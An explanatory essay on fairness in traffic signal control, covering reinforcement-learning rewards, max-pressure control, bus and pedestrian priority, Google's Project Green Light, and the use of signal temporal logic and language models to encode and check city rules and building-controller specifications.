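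Researchers have concentrated on vehicles. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 44 papers on reinforcement learning for groups of signals and found that only two included pedestrians in the reward. Members of the same team wrote one of those two. According to the review's tables, two rewards included emissions and one included collision risk. About a quarter used queue length alone.

### Twenty cars or one bus

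Suppose a junction has two phases. The main-road phase would release 20 cars carrying an average of 1.2 people each, and the side-road phase would release two such cars and a bus with 50 passengers.

| What the signal counts | Main road | Side road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 20 | 3 |
| People in vehicles | 24 | 52.4 |

A controller that counts vehicles gives the green to the main road, and one that counts people gives it to the side road. If 29 pedestrians are also waiting to cross during the main-road phase, that phase would serve 53 people, slightly more than are in the bus and two cars on the side road. If no detector registers pedestrians, neither controller counts them.

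Counting people also requires data that most signals lack. If the bus has only five passengers, the side road's total falls to 7.4 and the main road should go first, but a loop under the road doesn't measure how many people are on a bus. Neither total includes how long anyone has already waited.

### Max-pressure control

Max-pressure control is a rule for choosing the next phase from the queues around a junction. Al Asif, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*, trace it to a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks. For each movement, such as turning left from one road into another, the controller calculates a weight:

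w = x − Σ r · y

x is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement. Each y is a queue at the far end of the road they would enter, and r is the share of vehicles that join that queue. The pressure of a phase is the sum of its movements' weights, each multiplied by the number of vehicles that can make the movement per period. The phase with the highest pressure gets the next green.

If both phases in the example discharge vehicles at the same rate and the roads ahead are empty, the main road gets the green light because its weight is 20 and the side road's is 3. If the main road's next junction already has a queue of 18, the main road's weight falls to 2 and the side road gets the green light. The bus then goes first because of the queue ahead on the main road, and its 50 passengers don't affect the decision.

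Max-pressure is attractive because it provably keeps the network's average queues from growing without limit if any signal plan could, and each junction needs data only from itself and its neighbours. The original proof assumes that roads can hold unlimited queues and that the shares turning each way stay fixed. It limits the average queue but not any one person's wait, so a lone car on a side road can wait a long time while the main road's pressure stays higher.

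Al Asif and colleagues point out that the original theory, which was about radio networks, has no equivalent of pedestrians. Later researchers have added pedestrians. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) cites one version that considers pedestrian queues and others that give priority to buses and full cars. There have been few field trials of any version. In one trial, a version based on travel times reduced travel times by 4% compared with optimised fixed timings.

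### A reward that counts the longest waits

A typical RL reward for a signal is minus the number of waiting vehicles:

r(t) = −(q_N + q_E + q_S + q_W)

Each q is the queue on one of the four approaches. A car that waits for 40 seconds lowers the reward by 1 in each of those seconds, or 40 in total, so maximising this reward minimises the total waiting time of all vehicles. The reward falls by 100 whether one driver waits for 100 seconds or ten drivers wait for 10 seconds each.

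Raeis and Leon-Garcia (2021), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fair Traffic Signal Control*, changed the reward so that each additional second a vehicle waits lowers it by more than the second before. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), among others, had already worked on the problem in *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, but the 2021 formula is easy to follow. A vehicle that has waited d seconds lowers the reward in that second by 1 + α(2d − 1), where α sets the importance of fairness. Over a total wait of w seconds, this adds up to w + αw².

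Suppose one plan makes ten drivers wait 20 seconds each, and another makes nine wait 10 seconds and the tenth wait 100. The total wait is 200 seconds under the first plan and 190 under the second, so the second scores better under the ordinary reward. The squared waits add up to 4,000 and 10,900. If the penalty is the total wait plus α times the sum of squared waits, then with α = 2 the penalties are 8,200 and 21,990, and the first plan scores better. An α of 0.01 would be enough to reverse the choice.

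Raeis and Leon-Garcia tested this on one junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Setting α to 2 instead of 0 reduced both the longest wait and the wait that only 5% of vehicles exceeded. On the main road, the longest wait was also shorter than under max-pressure or hand-written rules. On the side road, the new controller and max-pressure did about equally well.

This simulation did not include pedestrians. Each signal phase had to last at least 10 seconds, including the amber, partly to give them time to cross. But the main road had six lanes, and a person walking at 1.2 metres per second takes 15 seconds to cross 18 metres. A controller could therefore be fair to every driver and still change the lights before someone had finished crossing.

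### Fairer versions of the systems cities already use

Riehl and colleagues tried to make SCOOT and SCATS fairer instead of replacing them. The exact software is secret, so they built a version from published descriptions. They tested it in SUMO on a main road with five signalised junctions in Esslingen, Germany, using traffic from a weekday afternoon peak.

One change, the waiting-time version, gives the busiest approach less extra green when vehicles on the other approaches have waited a long time in total. The other, the early-green version, can end a green early if a vehicle has just arrived at a red light and faces a long wait, then gives the shortened phase its time back in the next cycle. The table gives averages over 20 runs. The Gini coefficient is 0 when every vehicle has the same delay and approaches 1 when a few vehicles have nearly all of it.

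| Controller | Average delay (s) | Longest delay (s) | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle | 325 | 2,677 | 0.64 |
| Max-pressure | 145 | 1,247 | 0.58 |
| SCOOT/SCATS model | 127 | 878 | 0.51 |
| Waiting-time version | 114 | 852 | 0.50 |
| Early-green version | 129 | 808 | 0.50 |

The waiting-time version reduced the average delay by 10%, so fairness and efficiency don't always conflict. Its effect on the longest delay is less certain, because that delay varied by about 300 seconds between runs.

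Riehl and colleagues also conclude that the waiting-time version reduces the disadvantage of drivers who start on side roads, but the evidence is mixed. The median delay fell from 138 to 129 seconds for side-road drivers and from 115 to 98 for main-road drivers, so the gap between them grew even though both groups gained. A separate table shows a smaller gap, with average delays of 144 and 143 seconds. Those figures can't come from the same runs as the overall average of 114, because an overall average can't be lower than the averages of both groups.

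All of these measures compare vehicles. Eleven bus lines run through the simulated network, but the Gini coefficient gives a full bus the same weight as a car.

### Counting every person equally

Zhang and colleagues wrote a reward that subtracts 1 for every person delayed at each moment, whether in a car, on a bus or at a crossing. They tested it on the Elgin Street junctions in VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator, with seven patterns of traffic and nine other controllers for comparison. These are some of the rush-hour results:

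| Controller | Delay per vehicle (s) | Wait per pedestrian (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 311 | 304 |
| Fixed timings with a green wave | 258 | 309 |
| CMRM, an earlier RL method | 238 | 57 |
| New person-counting controller | 134 | 72 |

In a green wave, neighbouring signals turn green in sequence so that a group of cars can pass through without stopping. It helped drivers here but not pedestrians. Both fixed plans look like weak baselines, because an average wait of five minutes for a walk light implies a cycle of about ten minutes, and few pedestrians would wait that long. The new controller's results against CMRM are more useful. It cut total person delay by 29% but made pedestrians wait 15 seconds longer.

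A lower total delay can hide longer waits for pedestrians. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues removed a component of their method called action branching and reran the ordinary off-peak traffic. Total person delay was 16% lower with the component than without it, and vehicle delay fell from 130 to 98 seconds, but the average wait on foot rose from 51 to 77 seconds. The researchers think this is probably because far more people were in vehicles than on foot.

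The reward treats people equally in that a second of anyone's time has the same weight. It therefore favors the plan with the shortest total wait, even if a small group waits longer, just as majority rule in a shared room can leave a minority worse off. A city could give pedestrians a higher weight because they stand in the rain and breathe the exhaust. Any choice of weight is political, including the current weight of 1.

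Even a count of delayed people depends on how the software defines delay. Zhang and colleagues count the occupants of any vehicle slower than 5 km/h as delayed. *Spatio-temporal dual-stage hypergraph MARL for human-centric multimodal corridor traffic signal control* (2026) uses a similar reward for cars, buses and trams but sets the threshold at 0.02 km/h. A tram carrying 100 people at 2 km/h adds 100 delayed people under the first threshold and none under the second.

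### Priority for buses and ambulances

Some cities give buses priority by extending a green light or starting it early. Adam and Schmidtner (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority*, trained controllers whose bus priority an operator can adjust during the day with a weight from 0 to 1. They tested 13 junctions modelled on real ones in US cities, one at a time, in the traffic simulator SUMO. The baseline was fair because it used the best fixed timings for each junction, found by exhaustive search. The last column gives the average delay for the most delayed 10% of vehicles other than buses.

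| Junction and setting | Bus delay (s) | Other vehicles (s) | Worst tenth (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, fixed plan | 23.2 | 23.2 | 68.9 |
| New York, weight 0.3 | 16.6 | 10.1 | 57.9 |
| New York, weight 0.7 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 61.5 |
| Chicago, fixed plan | 93.7 | 92.0 | 295.0 |
| Chicago, weight 0.3 | 36.4 | 57.4 | 165.0 |
| Chicago, weight 0.5 | 30.7 | 58.3 | 173.7 |
| Chicago, weight 0.7 | 32.9 | 65.3 | 198.0 |

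In New York, raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 saves each bus 5.3 seconds and delays every other vehicle by 2.2 seconds. A bus with 50 passengers therefore saves 265 person-seconds, while a car with 1.2 people loses 2.6. Total person delay falls if there are fewer than about 100 cars per bus. If the bus carries only five passengers, the limit is about ten cars. The controller can't distinguish these two cases because Adam and Schmidtner left the number of passengers out of its inputs.

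At one Chicago junction, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 didn't clearly help buses, while the most delayed tenth of other vehicles waited 24 seconds longer. At another Chicago junction, where the researchers had tuned their training settings, the learned controller delayed other vehicles by an average of at least 81 seconds at every weight, compared with 70 under the fixed plan. The researchers recommend keeping the weight within bounds and lowering it if the longest delays pass a threshold.

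Ambulances and fire engines have a stronger claim to priority, and they are rare enough that giving it to them should delay other people little. In simulations of the controller *ReasonLight* (2026), ordinary vehicles waited 11 seconds on average with no emergency vehicles present, and adding emergency vehicles had only a limited effect. *SIGMA* (2026) combines emergency priority with queues, fair waiting times and smooth phase changes, and lets a traffic authority change the weight of each when its priorities change. An ambulance's route may still conflict with another department's road closure, a kind of problem the next section covers.

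### Streets with more walkers than cars

Counting people has a very different effect on a university campus. *DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models a 750-metre street in the United States with 2,223 pedestrians and 202 vehicles an hour. Its controller detects vehicles up to 100 metres from a junction and people within 5 metres of a crossing. The controller's penalty grows exponentially with the product of the longest current wait and the number of people or vehicles waiting.

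In the SUMO traffic simulator, the controller cut waiting time by 79% for pedestrians and 65% for vehicles compared with fixed signal timings. However, Poudel and colleagues report that the resulting waits were about the same as at these crossings with no signals. Most of the gain therefore came from removing delay the fixed signals had caused. Signals may still be worth having for safety, which waiting times don't measure.

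A second RL program chose where to put the crossings between junctions and reduced them from seven to four. The average time people took to reach a crossing fell by 23%. That average doesn't show whether someone who lived beside one of the removed crossings now has to walk further.

There is less evidence about differences between neighbourhoods. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulated traffic on the road networks of three large cities and found that differences in delay between zones grew as demand rose. These differences were larger between the zones where trips began than between the zones where they ended. The study is about coordinating fleets of autonomous vehicles, so it doesn't show that signals cause the same gaps, but it suggests that reporting delay by the neighbourhood where a trip starts would be a useful check.

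### Google's Green Light

Google's Project Green Light uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic and recommend new signal timings, such as a slightly shorter red at quiet hours or a green wave across several junctions. Engineers review each recommendation before deciding whether to use it, according to The Star's *How Google is helping regulate traffic and reduce CO2 emissions at intersections* (2024). Google (2025) reported in May that the project was live in 18 cities and had expanded to 114 junctions in Boston.

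Google says that early numbers show the potential to reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%. These figures describe the best results, not the average. According to the notes to Google's *Project Green Light’s work to reduce urban emissions using AI*, the estimate for stops comes from Google's comparison of traffic before and after changes made in tests in 2022 and 2023. The emissions estimate comes from a US Department of Energy model based on driving patterns, not from air measurements at the junctions. A before-and-after comparison may not separate the effect of new timings from that of a school holiday or nearby roadworks unless it includes similar junctions where the timings did not change.

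These headline figures describe vehicles. They don't show whether people waited longer to cross, whether bus passengers gained, or the longest time a driver waited on a side street. Driving data from phones can't show how long people wait to cross, because it leaves out pedestrians. An engineer reviewing a recommendation can still reject it if it makes a crossing worse, but would need pedestrian counts from another source.

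Google presents Green Light as a way to lower emissions, while the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* describes it as a way to improve traffic flow in congested areas. The same change can serve both goals, but a city that wants cleaner air should also check whether the number of cars has changed. Vancouver has time to do this during its pilot, which began on 17 July 2026 and runs until the end of 2027 at no cost to the city, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*.

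### The case for a lower average, and its costs

The best argument for minimising average delay is that most people pass through many junctions. A driver who loses 20 seconds on a side street today may gain 30 on a main road tomorrow, so over a year the plan with the lowest average should leave most travellers better off. Less stopping also saves fuel. Fairness can also waste green time, because a signal that changes for every lone car loses several seconds of it on each change.

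This argument is weaker for people whose losses don't even out. Someone who lives on a side street meets the same red light every morning, and someone who doesn't drive gets none of the gains on the main road.

A signal that works well for all drivers can still serve pedestrians badly. With Melbourne's four phases, amber and all-red periods take up 20 seconds of every cycle, whatever its length. A 70-second cycle leaves 50 seconds of green (71%), while a 120-second cycle leaves 100 seconds (83%). Longer cycles therefore move more cars, and Riehl and colleagues' model of SCOOT and SCATS lengthens the cycle when the busiest lane is nearly full. But if the walk light comes on for 10 seconds once per cycle, going from a 70-second to a 120-second cycle raises the longest wait to cross from 60 to 110 seconds, and the average from 26 to 50.

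Faster roads can also attract traffic, as some people switch from another route, another hour or the bus. Planners call this induced demand. Simulations with a fixed number of trips, like the one in Esslingen, can't show it. If new timings cut emissions per trip by 10%, about 11% more trips would cancel the gain.

Average person delay is a reasonable main objective for a city, as long as it includes pedestrians and a separate limit protects them from very long waits. In the Melbourne example, a 60-second limit on waits at crossings would require the 70-second cycle, which leaves about 14% less green time for traffic than the 120-second one. Some cities will consider that loss too large for a busy main road.

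## Writing city requirements in formal logic and finding conflicts between services

A 60-second limit on waits at a crossing is easy to check because it specifies a place, a quantity and a number. Many city rules are vaguer. Suppose a city ordinance requires noise near schools to stay low. A burst water main closes a main road, and the traffic service, the software that manages the city's signals, requests permission to divert cars past a primary school. Whether the diversion breaks the ordinance depends on what distance counts as "near", which hours the rule covers, how the city measures noise and how much noise is too much.

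Suppose the council requires average noise to stay below 55 decibels (dB) within 1 km of any school, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days. The forecast with the diversion is 58 dB, so the diversion would break the rule. Software can work this out only because the council chose a specific limit, area and time period, and people could dispute those choices. A parent, for example, might care about noise in the playground but very little about the rest of the kilometre.

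Gaps like these are common. *CitySpec* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 1,500 rules from over 100 cities. About 28% gave no location, 29% did not properly specify what the limit applied to, and 90% gave no time or only a default such as "always". Most readers assume that a rule with no stated time always applies, but a school-noise rule that applies at 3 a.m. in August could stop night-time roadworks without helping any pupils.

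### Always, eventually, until

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time. A signal is any such quantity, for example the noise at one sensor. The simplest formula compares a signal with a number, as in noise < 55. The words "and", "or" and "not" combine formulas, and three operators add time:

- always[a,b] φ is true if φ holds at every moment from a to b.
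- eventually[a,b] φ is true if φ holds at some moment from a to b.
- φ until[a,b] ψ is true if ψ becomes true at some moment from a to b and φ holds up to then.

"Security staff visit the school at least once a week" becomes always(eventually[0, 7 days] visit). Without the outer "always", one visit in the first week would satisfy the formula, even if nobody visited again. "The road stays closed until the pipe is mended" becomes closed until[0, 6 hours] mended. This formula is false if the repair takes seven hours, even if the road stays closed throughout, because "until" requires the second event to happen within the time limit. The rule is stricter than intended if the engineer meant only that nobody may reopen the road early.

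A formula is either true or false, but an operator also needs to know how badly a rule is broken. Robustness is a number that measures this. For an upper limit c on a signal x, it is

ρ = c − x

The robustness ρ is positive when x is below the limit and negative when it is above. "Always" takes the smallest ρ in the period, because one violation breaks the rule, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. If a sensor reads 52, 54, 58 and 53 dB in four successive hours and the limit is 55 dB, ρ is 3, 1, −3 and 2. The robustness of "always below 55" is then −3, and that of "eventually below 55" is 3.

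Robustness is also a margin for error. Ma, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Spatial-Temporal Specification-Based Monitoring System for Smart Cities*, show that if a rule holds with a robustness of 3 dB, it also holds for any readings that differ from the original readings by less than 3 dB at every moment and place. The same theorem covers violations when applied to "not φ". If a forecast breaks the limit by 3 dB, there is still a violation as long as the forecast is wrong by less than 3 dB. When robustness is exactly zero, the verdict depends on whether the council meant "below 55" or "at most 55".

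### Averages and counts over an area

STL has no operator for "within 1 km of any school". *SaSTL* (Ma, Bartocci and colleagues, 2019) extends it to Spatial Aggregation Signal Temporal Logic, which represents a city as a set of locations with distances between them and labels such as "School". One new operator takes the average, sum, maximum or minimum of the readings in an area and compares it with a limit. The other counts the locations where a formula holds, or gives their share of the total. "Everywhere" and "somewhere" are special cases of counting.

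The council's rule now fits on one line:

everywhere[School] always[8:00, 15:00] ( average[0–1 km] noise < 55 )

Suppose four sensors lie within 1 km of the school. This is the forecast with the diversion:

| Time | Four sensors (dB) | Average (dB) | Robustness (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 p.m. | 49, 52, 54, 57 | 53 | +2 |
| 2 p.m. | 52, 56, 60, 64 | 58 | −3 |
| 3 p.m. | 50, 53, 55, 58 | 54 | +1 |

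"Always" takes the smallest value, −3 dB. "Everywhere" then takes the smallest value across all the schools, so the result is still −3 even if every other school is well below the limit. A runtime monitor, which is software that checks a running system's data against its specification, detects the negative number and flags the diversion before the signals change. It can also report the school and hour at which the limit would be exceeded. The operator needs a second forecast, without the diversion, to know whether the diversion causes the violation. Refusing the diversion would keep the rule if that forecast peaks at 54 dB, but would make no difference if it also peaks at 58.

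The word "average" is still ambiguous. SaSTL's operator takes the ordinary mean of the decibel figures, but decibels are logarithmic, so acoustic engineers usually average the sound energy instead. For the four readings at 2 p.m., averaging the energy gives 60.1 dB and a robustness of −5.1. An average over a kilometre can also conceal a loud street, and the sensor reading 64 dB might be the one beside the playground. In one of their own examples, Ma and colleagues therefore pair an average limit of 50 dB with a maximum of 80 dB.

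A more serious problem is that SaSTL treats an area without readings as satisfying the rule, and the later version gives such an area a robustness of infinity. The Chicago network that the researchers used had 118 sensor locations in 606 square kilometres. A circle with a radius of 1 km would contain 0.6 sensors on average, so many schools there would pass the council's rule because they have no sensors nearby. A city that uses this logic needs a separate check that every school has working sensors nearby.

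### Choosing between services that disagree

Meiyi Ma and others began this line of work at the University of Virginia before SaSTL existed. *CityResolver* (Ma, Stankovic and Feng, 2018) describes a system for settling conflicts between city services. Services send their requested actions to an operations centre, which holds them while it checks for two kinds of conflict. In the first, two services request opposing actions from the same device, such as a green light for an avenue and a green light for the cross street. In the second, the combined effects of the services' actions would break a city rule, as with the diversion past the school.

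With n requested actions there are 2ⁿ ways to accept some and reject the rest, too many to simulate one by one. CityResolver first narrows them down with an integer linear program, an optimisation whose variables are whole numbers. Each action i has a weight wᵢ for its priority and a variable μᵢ that is 1 if the centre accepts it and 0 if not:

maximise Σ wᵢ · μᵢ

subject to μᵢ + μⱼ ≤ 1 for actions that contradict each other, and μᵢ = μⱼ for actions that only work together. The centre may also accept at most one of several alternatives.

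In the paper's example, a traffic service requests seven green lights along 1st Avenue in Manhattan, each with a weight of 1, and allows a shorter green at the third. An emergency service requests three greens on East 4th Street, each with a weight of 2, and one of them conflicts with the third green on 1st Avenue. Rejecting both the long and short versions of that green and accepting everything else scores 6 + 6 = 12. Keeping the long green and rejecting the two emergency actions that depend on each other scores 7 + 2 = 9.

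The system then simulates the city under each of the best few options and measures how badly each one breaks the rules. Robustness alone can mislead because it measures only the worst moment. Suppose one diversion keeps the school at 58 dB for an hour and another takes it to 70 dB for ten minutes. The first exceeds the limit by less at its worst moment (3 dB against 15), but the second spends less time over the limit (10 minutes against 60) and scores lower when the two measures are multiplied (150 dB-minutes against 180). CityResolver shows all three measures on a dashboard, and a person chooses an option.

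Ma and colleagues tested this on a simulation of lower Manhattan with ten services. They compared it with leaving conflicts unresolved and with CityGuard, their earlier system, which accepts only the highest-priority action.

| Services in conflict | Violations, no resolution | Violations, CityGuard | Violations, CityResolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, emergency | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Traffic, emergency, accident | 28 | 18 | 2 |
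| Traffic, parking, events | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Two pollution services, noise, events | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| Emergency, accident, repairs, pedestrians, noise | 39 | 32 | 4 |

The improvement came with longer waits for emergency vehicles in the first case, at 9.8 seconds per junction under CityResolver compared with 6.7 under CityGuard. The count of violations doesn't reflect this difference because both waits are within the 10-second limit, but an ambulance that crosses ten junctions would arrive about half a minute later under CityResolver.

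The noise results are hard to believe as predictions for a real street. In the same case, average noise fell from 72 dB under CityGuard to 47 dB under CityResolver. That drop requires more than 300 times less sound energy, yet the number of waiting vehicles fell only from 32 to 22. The simulation does show that the method can find compromises that a fixed priority misses.

CityResolver also assumes that services will tell the centre what they want and why, which private companies and rival departments may refuse to do. *DeResolver* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the services negotiate instead. A randomly chosen service proposes a setting and the others accept or reject it, until all agree. If time runs out, the centre imposes a default. Each service learns from past answers what the others are likely to accept. In a simulation based on real vehicle routes, three services negotiated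 over traffic lights. Compared with a priority-based method, pedestrians waited 33.1% less and weighted emissions fell by 12.1%, while vehicles waited 6.8% longer. This seems a good trade-off, but pedestrians gained because a service was negotiating for them. A school without one would have to rely on the centre's rules.

### A thousand city rules

SaSTL was based on a study of 1,000 rules from more than 70 cities, covering transport, energy, the environment, emergencies and public safety. About 80% named a kind of place, such as a park or a school, and 52% limited a total, average or count over an area. One New York rule limits engine idling next to any school to one minute. Ma and colleagues estimate that checking it would require monitoring about 40,000 data streams, from 20 street segments around each of about 2,000 schools.

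Graduate students then judged which rules each logic could express in a single formula. Plain STL could express 184, two earlier logics with distances 431, and SaSTL 950. The remaining 50 had missing elements, depended on complicated formulas or many variables, or referred to another section of the code. SaSTL's 95% coverage is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose only rules that already contained numbers. Chen and colleagues note that most city rules are qualitative or imprecise and must be rewritten before they can be added to such a collection.

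Ma and colleagues replayed Chicago sensor data from January 2017 to May 2019 as if it were arriving live, and checked it against 80 rules every three hours. One rule required average air quality within 5 km of every school to stay better than "moderate". Chicago violated this rule more than 20% of the time, most often between 11 a.m. and 2 p.m. No official acted on the results, so the trial shows that the monitor can process a city's data, but not whether a city would respond.

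A conventional method needed about two hours to check all 80 rules. The researchers cut this to 30 minutes by finding the schools first, ignoring sensors that were not near one, and dividing the work between processors. In a simulation of New York, the new method took 26 seconds to check a rule about school noise over the next 30 minutes. The conventional method took 35 minutes, so its warning would have come after the noise was over.

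The New York simulation ran for 30 days with ten services and about 10,000 simulated sensors. The researchers compared SaSTL with a version that applied plain STL to each location separately. The SaSTL monitor recorded 173 violations and the STL monitor 219. This difference is weak evidence of a safer city, since averaging can make a single loud corner disappear from the count. The waiting times are better evidence. Pedestrians waited 61 seconds on average with SaSTL, 131 with STL and 190 with no monitor. (The text of the paper gives a 47.2% improvement for pedestrians over no monitor, but that is the figure for vehicles. The table implies 68%.)

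### Asking the policy maker what the rule means

City officials rarely write temporal logic. Chen and colleagues built CitySpec to translate English rules into one such logic, SaSTL. The program checks each sentence for five parts: what the rule measures, what that applies to, the place, the time and the limit. If a rule allows fewer than ten taxis from 7 to 8 a.m. but names no place, the program prompts the official for one, and the official might answer "within 200 metres of all the schools". CitySpec then shows the formula next to a plain sentence built from the five parts, for the official to confirm or correct.

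Setting the distance is a policy decision. Increasing it from 200 metres to 500 would bring more than six times the area under the rule, so a council might want to vote on it.

The first version of the system translated 59.02% of sentences entirely correctly. Chen and colleagues raised this to 86.64% by training the model on artificial rules, made by inserting 3,061 phrases from city documents into 336 sentence patterns. The system did worse in a city whose vocabulary it had never seen. For Seattle, accuracy started below 50% and rose to between 81% and 85% after the model learned the local terms. No policy makers took part. The researchers entered existing rules and answered the system's questions themselves, and each rule needed 0.8 rounds of questions on average and four at most. Real officials might disagree about the answers.

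### Language models as translators, 2025 and 2026

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), a paper on linear temporal logic, reports that industry still relies mainly on experts to translate requirements into logic by hand. Linear temporal logic is related to STL but deals with events instead of measured quantities. According to the paper, words such as "unless" are difficult to translate because they imply an order of events without stating it.

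*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in requirements written in ordinary language. A vague rule lacks information. "Noise must stay low," for example, gives no number. An ambiguous rule has several plausible meanings. "No more than ten minutes above 55 dB in a school day" could limit each noisy spell or the total noisy time. The system asks about vagueness, then ambiguity, before translating the rule into logic. Its formulas matched the reference exactly 67% of the time on one set of test sentences and 71% on another. General-purpose models that translated directly scored between 29% and 57%, but these models dated from 2025 or earlier. Exact matching can also mark correct translations as wrong, because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing.

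The paper's own illustration shows how easily an error gets through. After both rounds of questions, the rule is that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, then x₂ will decrease by 0.5 for the 30 seconds after x₁ first does so. The published formula is

eventually[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → always[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

The second half covers only the first 30 seconds, which may end before x₁ exceeds its threshold. It also requires x₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to fall by 0.5. People make smaller translation errors too. The SaSTL papers translate "at least 90% of the streets" as a share greater than 0.9, so a city with exactly 90% of its streets clean would meet the written requirement but violate the formula.

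Some systems target particular sources of error. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) keeps several readings of an ambiguous sentence instead of silently picking one. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model call ordinary software for unit conversions and arithmetic, because a model that reads "half an hour" as 30 seconds produces a valid formula with the wrong meaning. They also distinguish being above a threshold from rising through it. If "rises above 55 dB" is read as a crossing, a noise alarm would stay silent all morning at a school where the noise was already 58 dB when the monitor started and stayed there.

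The best results come from translating the formula back into English and checking it against what the person meant. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a projector blind that must remain closed for the next five minutes. A small model wrote "eventually" where it needed "always". Translated back, the formula required the blind to be closed at some point in the next 300 seconds, a mistake that a user who has never seen a formula can spot. After the correction, the model produced the right formula.

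The strongest models wrote correct formulas for 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes about 89% of the time in one attempt and 99.2% after feedback. Telling a model only that it was wrong helped much less. The newest model reached 89.9% this way, compared with 99.5% when the feedback explained the mistake. Another language model played the user in these tests, but Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with people. With the four strongest models, participants accepted a formula in 92.5% to 100% of sessions, usually after at most one extra message.

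An accepted formula can still be wrong. Experts checked 634 formulas that had passed the automated version of this process and found five incorrect. At that rate, a city with 1,000 rules would approve about eight incorrect formulas. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) suggests adding aids for non-specialists. It has models explain which words produced which part of the formula, and it discusses a tool that draws the formula as a timeline. A city could also test each formula on a few invented days, some of which obviously break the rule.

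Ye and Yin's method treats the user's intention as the standard of correctness. A user knows what they meant about a projector blind, but an ordinance may have no single intention behind it. A council may have passed "noise near schools must stay low" because its members could each read it differently. If so, the official who answers the software's questions is making a decision that the council avoided.

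### Which rule gives way

Suppose the closed road also delays ambulances, and a second rule limits their wait at a junction to 10 seconds. The operator has three options, with invented forecasts:

| Option | School noise, robustness (dB) | Ambulance wait, robustness (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Divert all the cars | −3 | +4 |
| Divert half of them | −1 | −2 |
| Divert none | +1 | −8 |

Every option breaks a rule. The logic can reliably show this before the cars reach the school, which is useful, but it doesn't determine which option to take. The robustness of "both rules hold" is the smaller of the two numbers, which is −3 for the first option, −2 for the second and −8 for the third, so diverting half the cars looks best. If the engineer had measured the wait in minutes, the ambulance values would be +0.07, −0.03 and −0.13. The combined values would then be −3, −1 and −0.13, and diverting none would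 look best. Changing the units changes which option looks best, just as it can change the effect of a weight in a building controller's objective.

CityResolver measures the percentage of time each requirement is violated, which avoids comparing different units but treats an hour of noise as equal to an hour of delayed ambulances. A ranking is better. If ambulances come first, the operator diverts all the cars and the school gets an extra 3 dB of noise. Ma and colleagues let officials set such a ranking in advance. In their example, a rule that protects emergency vehicles automatically selects an option that breaks the school's noise limit. That may well be right, but the school should be able to find out who made the ranking and when.

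The forecast may also be wrong. If its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 dB, a forecast of 58 dB means about a 93% chance that the school exceeds 55 dB. A forecast of 54 dB passes the check, but there is still about a 30% chance that the school will exceed the limit. A cautious city could require a robustness of at least 4 dB, which cuts that chance to about 2%, but it would then refuse many harmless diversions. CityResolver's simulations include rush hours, weather and planned events but not accidents, so the monitor has to keep checking real readings after the operator approves an action.

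Some values have no signal to forecast. The weekly security visit is easy to express and check, but the formula only counts visits and does not measure whether pupils feel safe or watched. One of the Chicago rules required bright light in blocks with a high crime rate. Floodlights would satisfy it even in a block where residents feel the city treats them as suspects. A survey could measure these feelings, with the same difficulties as comfort votes, but it could not provide new readings every few minutes.

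SaSTL can partly express fairness between neighbourhoods. It compares an average or a count with a fixed number, so to write "no district takes more than twice its share of diversions", someone must first define the share as a new signal. Without such a rule, the traffic service could send cars past the same school every time a road closes, with noise at 54 dB, and the monitor would never flag it. The council can still write a requirement in words next to the formulas, for example that a named official must speak to the school before approving a third diversion in a month.

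## Checking that a building controller does what was specified

Suppose the specification for an office requires at least 20 °C in every occupied room. The contractor might program 18 °C by mistake. The program might be correct, but a stuck valve could hold one room at 17 °C. Or everything might work for a year, until the first week at −20 °C causes a learned controller to do something it has never done before.

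An engineer can find the programming mistake by comparing the installed logic with the specified logic, and the stuck valve by comparing the building's data with the rule. The cold week is harder to check because it hasn't happened yet, so there is no data from it. Designers instead rely on simulations, software that blocks unsafe actions, and mathematical guarantees, all of which depend on assumptions about the building.

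### Comparing the installed logic with the specified logic

Designers usually describe control logic in English, and a contractor then programs it, sometimes by reusing the program from a similar job. Wetter, Ehrlich and colleagues (2022), in *OpenBuildingControl*, point out that nobody can formally test an English description, and that even standards leave gaps. One international standard for building automation defines a proportional-integral controller without specifying how to prevent windup. Windup overheated the room in the shutdown that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues simulated.

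Wetter and colleagues also estimate how much energy such errors waste. Earlier studies found that correcting faults in existing buildings saved a median of 16% of energy, and that control problems accounted for about three quarters of the potential savings. Multiplying these figures gives savings of about 12% for buildings with large central systems. These buildings make up roughly half of US commercial floor area, so the average across all commercial floor area is about 6%. The estimate assumes that every control problem comes from a failure to follow the specification. Some problems probably come from the specification itself, and checking the controller against it would not find those.

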